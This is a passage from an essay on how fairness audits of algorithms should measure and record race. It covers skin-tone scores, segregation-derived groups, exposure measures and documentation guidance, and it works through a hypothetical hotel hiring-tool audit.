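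*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) combined race labels with this measure in a study of image generators. When the researchers asked for pictures of a doctor or chief executive, more than two-thirds of the people shown had light skin. Their system rewrites such requests to match a target the user chooses. For example, a language model might look up the racial make-up of doctors, and the system would then ask for "a doctor who is Asian" in the matching proportion of prompts.

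The prompts use race because employment statistics usually do. Nizam and Davis score the images by skin tone instead, because they don't think anyone can reliably infer race from appearance. If pᵢ is the share of images with each skin tone and qᵢ is the target share, then

alignment error = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

If the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin, a set with 70%, 20% and 10% has an error of 0.21, while a set with 40%, 30% and 30% has an error of 0.007. The rewritten prompts moved skin tones in the intended direction.

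But the researchers could calculate this error only when the target was also a set of skin tones. In one example, the language model's target for doctors was 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. These figures don't correspond to particular shares of light, medium and dark skin, so for targets like this the researchers reported only whether skin tones became lighter or darker. An auditor using skin tone to check a promise about racial representation would have the same problem.

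Auditors can use skin tone to test image software and to reveal colourism, the worse treatment of darker-skinned people within a racial group. Benthall and Haynes cite evidence of colourism among Black Americans in schools and the criminal justice system.

Skin tone is much less useful for auditing software that reads résumés, which usually contain names and employment histories but no pictures. Even in photographs, sorting people by skin tone can miss racial disparities. If face recognition fails on 9 of 100 East Asian faces and 3 of 300 White ones, and an annotator rates all 400 as light-skinned, the audit will report a 3% error rate for light-skinned people and hide the difference between 9% for East Asian faces and 1% for White ones.

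### Could segregation data define new groups?

Benthall and Haynes want to detect racial inequality without relying on official categories. Their proposal starts from segregation, which normally requires racial labels to measure. For each neighbourhood, a common measure compares the share of the city's White residents who live there with the share of its Black residents who do:

D = ½ × Σ |White share in neighbourhood i − Black share in neighbourhood i|

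If a city has two neighbourhoods, and one contains 80% of its Black residents and 20% of its White residents, D is 0.6. Complete segregation would give 1.

Benthall and Haynes reverse the procedure by using differences between neighbourhoods to define the groups. An auditor would collect characteristics connected with race, such as skin tone, social class and national origin, and total them for each neighbourhood. The auditor would then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination that varies most between neighbourhoods.

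Here is a simplified example with two neighbourhoods:

| Characteristic | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 80% | 20% | 3 |
| Low income | 70% | 30% | 2 |
| Parents born abroad | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The weights are proportional to the differences between the neighbourhoods. A dark-skinned person on a low income scores 5, a dark-skinned person on a higher income scores 3, and a light-skinned person on a low income scores 2. The auditor still has to choose the cut-off between groups. A cut-off of 2.5 divides people by skin tone alone, while a cut-off of 1.5 puts light-skinned people on low incomes in the same group as everyone with dark skin.

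Auditors could use the same technique to look for groups in social networks by analysing the characteristics of people who know each other. Its main attraction is that the groups can change with place and time, so an auditor in another country wouldn't have to use American categories.

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested such a system. They suggest checking whether its groups match recognised races, which would require the labels the method is meant to avoid. A mismatch could mean that the method had failed to address racial inequality, or that it had found a previously unrecognised form of discrimination. The method would also need information about people's appearance, class and origins, which could be more intrusive than asking them to tick a box for their race.

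Hanna and colleagues approve of tying the measure to a specific inequality but raise three objections:

- **Race already shapes how people sort one another.** Replacing it with inferred groups avoids measuring that. A recruiter who rejects an applicant called Jamal is reacting to what the name suggests, whatever group a neighbourhood analysis would put him in.
- **Race works differently in different institutions.** Groups based on residential segregation may be a poor guide to inequality in courts, schools or workplaces.
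- **Readers will probably treat the new groups as races anyway.** Customers of genetic testing companies already interpret ancestry results this way, although geneticists warn them not to.

The last objection most damages the case for replacing racial categories. If readers treat the inferred groups as races, the method could create new racial categories without weakening the old ones. The method seems more promising as a way to search for groups missing from the official list, alongside an ordinary comparison by race.

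### Measuring what people have been exposed to

If a race label partly stands for pollution, poverty or poor medical care, an auditor could try to measure those directly. For example, software might miss 30% of asthma attacks among people who live beside main roads and 10% among everyone else. Among patients who have attacks, 60% of Black patients and 20% of White patients might live beside such roads. If nothing else affects the errors, the software would miss 22% of attacks among Black patients (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%) and 14% among White patients.

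Comparing patients by race would reveal the gap of eight percentage points but not explain it. Comparing them by distance from main roads would suggest a remedy, such as adding traffic data, that would also help White patients who live beside those roads. For problems like this, measuring exposure is better than relying on race alone.

But the auditor has to know which exposures matter. If the gap were really 15 points, the roads would leave seven unexplained, and an auditor without race labels wouldn't know that anything was missing. Some exposures are almost impossible to record, including discrimination that the person affected never noticed. Detailed records of people's homes, incomes and illnesses also carry privacy risks.

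### Protecting groups without identifying them

Some machine learning methods try to protect groups without knowing who belongs to them. Models are normally trained to reduce the average error, which can leave a small group badly served. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues instead used distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to limit the harm to the worst-served group above a certain size, whoever its members are.

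A simple calculation shows how much protection such a guarantee can offer. In the worst case, every person the model gets wrong belongs to the same group, so

highest possible group error rate = overall error rate ÷ group's share of the population

The result can't exceed 100%:

| Group's share of the population | Highest possible error rate if 10% of all predictions are wrong | Highest possible error rate if 2% are wrong |
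|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 40% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

The limit applies to every group of that size, including groups that no government form lists. But for small groups it may guarantee nothing, even if the model is accurate overall. A real racial group would rarely contain all of a model's errors, so the limit is also a poor estimate of the actual racial gap.

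Focusing on the worst-served people can also make a model concentrate on cases that are hard only because someone recorded the outcome incorrectly. Preethi Lahoti and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). They trained a second model to find patterns in the first model's errors, then gave more weight to people who fitted those patterns. Isolated recording mistakes should have less influence because they don't form a pattern. The team still needed data with race labels to test whether the method helped racial groups.

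Neither method would have fixed the care-management software, because both treat the recorded outcome as correct. The software predicted cost, and its predictions were already roughly accurate for both Black and White patients. Further training could have made them more accurate and still left sicker Black patients out of the programme.

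## What should an audit record about race?

Even methods that protect groups without identifying their members need race labels for testing, and readers can't judge results broken down by race unless they know where the labels came from. Researchers have written a good deal of advice on what to disclose. They agree on most of it, but some of it conflicts, so an auditor can't follow it all.

### What the existing guidance asks for

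Hanna and colleagues ask fairness researchers to explain how they defined and measured race and which categories they used, and to collect several measures of race if possible. They also want researchers to ask first whether they need to divide the data by race. They cite Rashida Richardson and colleagues' survey of 13 American jurisdictions. In nine of these, predictive policing software had taken in data from a period when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This is a reason to distrust the software even before comparing its results by race.

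Mickel turned similar advice into a form called CIRCSheets, with 25 questions for the developers of a dataset or model. The questions cover who decides a person's category, whether people can choose more than one, whether ethnicity takes priority over race, and which countries the labels suit. Developers are also asked about their own cultural backgrounds and those of anyone who labelled the data.

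*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) focuses more on how organisations handle labels after collecting them. The guide, from the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, advises organisations to keep perceived characteristics separate from actual ones, store data no longer than necessary, and let people correct or delete their own data.

The most detailed advice comes from health research. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations, known as STANDING Together, developed with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Under these recommendations, anyone who compiles a health dataset should say who reported each personal attribute, whether anyone recoded or combined the answers, and how many are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to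 say". Compilers should also describe what they told people about the use of their data, and explain any recommendation they couldn't meet. The team tried out a draft on datasets about Covid-19, heart failure and mammography. Wide agreement among experts doesn't prove that datasets documented this way lead to fairer tools.

*Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers "points to consider" for each stage of building a medical model. Developers should ask what race stands for in the model and whether social factors, such as income or language, could replace or supplement it. They should also trace where the race data came from and every change made to it since. Were, Li and colleagues say their framework still needs testing on real cases.

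The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) advises medical researchers in general to decide at every stage of a study whether using race is appropriate. They should also explain their scientific reasoning in their publications, as Lowry (2024) notes in *New Report Calls for Changes to How Biomedical Research Uses Race*. They should report which categories they used (including which version of the federal list), whether participants classified themselves, what period the data come from, and whether anyone merged categories or estimated missing answers.

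The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to define how they determined race or ethnicity and to justify its relevance. The JAMA journals follow *Updated Guidance on the Reporting of Race and Ethnicity in Medical and Science Journals* (Flanagin, Frey and Christiansen, 2021), which also calls for authors to report who classified the participants, where the categories came from and whom "other" includes.

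### Where the advice conflicts

Alderman and colleagues want people to report their own attributes wherever possible. Hanna and colleagues would choose the measure to suit the outcome, so a study of discrimination might need observed race. The National Academies committee tells researchers not to rely solely on self-identification with the federal categories. These recommendations differ partly because different people write the documentation. The compiler of a dataset can't foresee every question later users will ask, so people's own answers are a sensible default, whereas an auditor has a particular harm in mind and can choose the label to fit it.

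Taking several measures of race also creates more sensitive data. Bogen advises against generating or storing labels in a form that anyone could easily connect to individuals. Osoba and colleagues at LinkedIn went further and rejected an early design because it would have stored race estimates, even in encrypted form. An auditor can reduce the privacy risk by deleting the second measure as soon as the totals are ready.

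The National Academies committee is the strictest about small groups. It says researchers should not combine categories solely to gain statistical power, or put people under "Other" or "non-White" who didn't choose that label. It allows researchers to combine two small groups for a scientific reason, such as exposure to the same environment. The JAMA guidance discourages using "other" for convenience but accepts it if authors define it. Alderman and colleagues ask only that compilers report how many people "other" covers and explain why.

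Sources disagree more sharply about old data. The National Academies committee concluded that researchers should stop using some older race data because of missing answers and catch-all categories. Alderman and colleagues assume that every dataset has limitations and ask compilers to be open about them. The committee's stricter view makes sense when choosing data to train a new model. But an audit of software already in use may have only the old labels to work with, and discarding them could leave a harmful system unexamined.

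Mickel's question about cultural background is worth keeping when an observer assigns the labels, since people from different places may classify the same face or name differently. The auditor's background is much less informative when applicants have reported their own race.

### One record for a fairness audit

The record below combines this guidance and adapts it for audits. Nobody has tested it yet. Here, a "coding" means all the choices that turn raw answers into the groups an audit compares: the source of the label, the categories and the rules for combining them. The last column marks a minimum set for auditors with little data.

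| Field | What the auditor writes | Minimum set? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the audit examines race, and which harm the auditor suspects | Yes |
| Dimension | Which dimension of race fits that harm, and whether the label captures it | No |
| Source | Who assigned the label, when, where and with what wording | Yes |
| Categories | Every option offered, and whether people could choose more than one | Yes |
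| Merging | Which groups the auditor combined and why, and how multiracial people count | Yes |
| Missing data and errors | How many people have no label, how the system treated them, and any known error rate | Counts only |
| Second coding | The main result under at least one other reasonable coding | No |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for each group, especially small ones | Yes |
| Exposures | Measured conditions that might explain a gap | No |
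| Limits | One sentence on what the label does not show | Yes |
| Data handling | What people consented to, who can see the labels, and when the auditor will delete them | Yes |

How an audit should classify multiracial people depends on the suspected harm. The National Academies committee says a study of discrimination might need to separate them by background, because multiracial people of different backgrounds are treated differently. It says a study of belonging might group them all together, because multiracial people of many backgrounds report having their identity questioned. When no single mechanism is obvious, the committee suggests comparing several ways of classifying them. It cites a study of men with HIV in which the classification of multiracial men determined whether the gap in stigma between Black and White men was statistically significant.

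### The record filled in for a hiring tool

Suppose a hotel chain uses software to screen applicants for reception jobs. The developers trained it on recruiters' past choices, and the recruiters had seen each applicant's name and full résumé. The chain's usual audit report has one line about Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.88, which is above the four-fifths threshold. With the record filled in, the same audit looks like this:

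| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The software may have learned to mark down résumés that made recruiters think an applicant was Black. |
| Dimension | Observed race, as a recruiter would judge it from a résumé. The application form collects only self-classified race, so the audit adds a second label. |
| Source | Form: 1,200 applicants, online, January to June 2026, "What is your race or ethnicity? Select all that apply." Second label: two former recruiters, July 2026, "What race would you take this applicant to be?" They did not see the software's decisions or the forms. |
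| Categories | Form: the five races on the 1997 federal list, Hispanic, and "prefer not to say". Recruiters: Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, unclear. |
| Merging | None in the main coding. On the form, 40 people ticked Black and another race. |
| Missing data and errors | 200 applicants gave no race. The software selected 30% of them and 38% of the others. The two recruiters disagreed about 150 résumés, and a third recruiter decided those. They marked 120 résumés as unclear. |
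| Second coding | Self-classified race, with and without the 40 multiracial applicants. |
| Uncertainty | Applicants seen as Black: 28% selected, with a 95% interval of 22% to 35%. Native American applicants, from the form: 4 of 12 selected, with an interval of 14% to 61%. |
| Exposures | Earlier hotel work: 60% of applicants seen as White had some, compared with 33% of those seen as Black. |
| Limits | The main label does not show how applicants identify, and a gap does not show that the software reacted to race itself. |
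| Data handling | The form explained both labels and let applicants opt out of the second. The chain sees only totals, and the auditor deletes the labels after the final report. |

The results depend on the label:

| Label | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classified, Black only | 70 of 200 (35.0%) | 200 of 500 (40.0%) | 0.88 |
| Self-classified, Black alone or with another race | 83 of 240 (34.6%) | 200 of 500 (40.0%) | 0.86 |
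| Observed from the résumé | 50 of 180 (27.8%) | 254 of 650 (39.1%) | 0.71 |

The rule for multiracial applicants hardly matters here. Chance could explain the gap under either version of self-classified race. But for observed race, a gap as large as the one found would appear less than 1% of the time if the software treated both groups alike.

The recruiters identified 110 of the 240 applicants who had ticked Black as Black. The software selected 32% of those 110 and 37% of the other 130, so the usual audit averaged the selection rates of people whose résumés suggested their race and people whose résumés did not. It also left out 70 applicants who had not given their race but whom the recruiters saw as Black, and the software selected only 15 of them (21%).

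The chain therefore has to report that its software selected applicants less often if their résumés made recruiters think they were Black, not only that the software passed for Black applicants. An employer covered by New York City's hiring law would still have to publish the ratios from applicants' own answers, so it would report this finding beside them.

The figures on hotel work stop the auditor from claiming too much in the other direction. The software selected 40% of the applicants seen as Black who had worked in a hotel and 21.7% of those who had not. If 60% of them had had that experience, as among applicants seen as White, their selection rate would have been

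0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 21.7% = 32.7%

The gap would then shrink from 11.3 percentage points to 6.4, with an interval of about −2 to 15, so experience might explain all or only part of the difference. Experience would not be an innocent explanation if other hotels had turned Black applicants away. The obvious next step is to swap the names on otherwise identical résumés.

### Fixing the coding in advance

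The chain now has three ratios and an obvious reason to prefer 0.88. If auditors may choose a coding after seeing the results, a longer record just gives them more codings to choose from.

The auditor should choose the main coding before anyone looks at the software's decisions by race. The auditor should also write down the label, the categories, the merging rules, the second coding and the statistical test, and leave a dated copy with someone outside the company, such as a regulator. The audit then reports the result under the main coding as its main finding, whatever it is. The auditor can change the plan for a good reason, such as a category that turns out to be empty, but has to publish the results under both the old plan and the new one.

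Medical researchers register their trials for the same reason. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials on heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

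Registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it, either. Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals for *COMPare* (2019) and judged that 58 had departed from their stated outcomes in ways that needed correcting. But they could find these departures only because the trial researchers had recorded their plans.

A company that is audited yearly also knows which coding made it look better last year, and could choose this year's coding accordingly. The safest default is to keep the same main coding from year to year and, in any year when it changes, to publish results under both the old and new codings. A company could also choose a convenient coding from the start, but the entries for purpose and dimension make that easier to spot. If the hotel chain says it is worried about recruiters' impressions but uses only applicants' own answers, a reader can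 see the mismatch.

Fixing the coding shouldn't prevent an auditor from investigating an unexpected result. The National Academies committee warns that searching for racial differences without a hypothesis can look like a "fishing expedition", but accepts that a chance finding may be worth following up. An auditor can report such a finding as a lead and test it on the next round of applicants.

### What can an auditor with little data record?

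An auditor who has inherited a spreadsheet can complete the minimum set in an afternoon. Some answers may be "unknown", which is still worth recording. For the Broward County data, the source entry could have read: "The sheriff's office supplied the labels. We do not know who assigned them or whether defendants were asked." Researchers who later used the data would then have known about this gap.

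Some auditors have addresses but no race labels. Bogen suggests that they compare places instead of guessing anyone's race. For example, an auditor could report that the software selected 25% of applicants from postcodes with mostly Black residents and 38% from postcodes with mostly White residents. The auditor shouldn't report the first figure as the selection rate for Black applicants, because some people in those postcodes are White and many Black applicants live elsewhere. Under limits, the auditor would write that the comparison concerns neighbourhoods.

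The full record takes more work, though not always much more. If each recruiter in the hotel example spent 20 seconds on a résumé, 1,200 résumés would take less than seven hours. Surveying applicants again or gathering work histories would take much longer. Were and colleagues point out that institutions that serve disadvantaged groups are less likely to have the staff and money to develop and monitor AI models. A small clinic that must produce the full record might give up on auditing, so it makes more sense to expect it from vendors and large employers.

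### Small groups and people who decline

Detailed records can expose individuals. If a hotel had one Samoan applicant and reported a selection rate of 0% for Samoans, anyone who knew her would learn that the software had rejected her.

Leaving out her row may not protect her, because readers who know that the software selected 442 people in total can add up the published groups and subtract. To prevent this, the auditor has to hide a second group or round the figures. LinkedIn sets minimum group sizes, requires legal approval and prohibits certain measurements, partly to stop people from working out individual data by comparing totals.

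Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only totals when individual data could identify or endanger someone, but the National Academies committee wants researchers to describe every group they recruited, including those too small to analyse. An auditor can satisfy both by naming the small groups in the public version and giving the figures to a regulator in confidence. Combining several years of applicants also makes the groups larger. If 12 Native Americans apply each year, five years of data would cover about 60.

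The hotel audit raises a harder problem because the recruiters recorded an apparent race for 200 people who had declined to give their own. The opt-out makes this more defensible, but some applicants may not have noticed it, and others may reasonably think they had already refused. If the auditor left out all 200, there would be 110 applicants seen as Black, of whom the software selected 35, and 575 seen as White, of whom it selected 227. The impact ratio would rise from 0.71 to 0.81, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

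The auditor could therefore lose the finding by respecting the refusals. There is no formula for deciding whether that is worth it. It seems fair to include people who were given clear notice and a real chance to opt out, provided the company never receives their labels. Without those protections, the auditor should leave them out and report how many there were. Either way, the auditor needs to decide before seeing the two ratios.

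### Can audits still be compared?

If every auditor chooses how to classify applicants by race according to the harm they suspect, one company's figure for Black applicants may be based on recruiters' impressions and another's on applicants' answers on a form. A regulator couldn't use those figures to rank the two companies, and an applicant couldn't use them to choose between the two.

The simplest answer is to include one common coding in every record, as either the main or second coding. In the United States this would be self-classified race in the current federal categories. Other employers' figures can be compared with the hotel chain's 0.88, but not with its 0.71. Auditors should also keep the original answers until the audit is over, so they can regroup them if the federal list changes.

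But a shared list of categories can make audits look more comparable than they are. Two employers' "Asian" applicants, for example, may come from quite different communities. Hanna and colleagues argue that standard categories don't solve the problems of measuring race, and that adopting them uncritically can make people forget where the categories came from. The common coding lets readers compare the figures, and the other entries help them judge whether the comparison is meaningful.

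### Do people fill in the forms?

There is little direct evidence on race, and it is not encouraging. Most of the fairness papers that Abdu and colleagues surveyed gave no reason for their racial categories, though the researchers who wrote them had no form to complete. Alderman and colleagues also report that health datasets often record demographic attributes too poorly to show how well the datasets represent different groups.

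Mickel's own example shows how hard it is to fill in a form after the data has been collected. When she completed a CIRCSheet for the COMPAS data, she recorded the information as unclear, missing or unknown for about half of the 25 questions. This is a single, especially badly documented case, so it is weak evidence of how often developers would complete the form for new data.

The evidence on dataset documentation in general is better. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 descriptions of datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had something in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Developers wrote least in the section on considerations for using the data, which should cover social effects, biases and limitations. People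 filling in a form about race would probably do the same, listing the categories but leaving the entry on limits blank.

A legal duty to publish an audit doesn't guarantee that the public can find it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the audits that New York City's law requires, and the students found 18. An outsider couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, didn't use automated hiring software, or had decided that the law didn't cover theirs.

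### Does documentation change what people do?

A company can fill in every field and keep using the same software. Mickel says the main benefit of her form comes from thinking about the answers, and that this benefit would shrink if people treated the form as another checklist item. Alderman and colleagues also intend their recommendations to prompt inquiry rather than serve as a checklist. But a company that finds the questions inconvenient has little reason to think hard about them.

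Documentation can help people notice problems. In a small experiment reported in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave engineers a task with an ethically problematic dataset. Those who also received a document describing the data were more likely to recognise the ethical issues. Engineers who notice a problem in an experiment may still not delay a product because of it.

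An audit record is more likely to change what people do if someone can reject an incomplete one. Silvia Maina, writing for the European Association of Science Editors, suggests that journal editors use Alderman and colleagues' recommendations to make authors check what their datasets leave out. Alderman and colleagues let funders and regulators decide whether to make the recommendations compulsory. Employers who buy hiring software could act sooner by refusing to sign a contract until the vendor supplies the record and the dated plan behind it.
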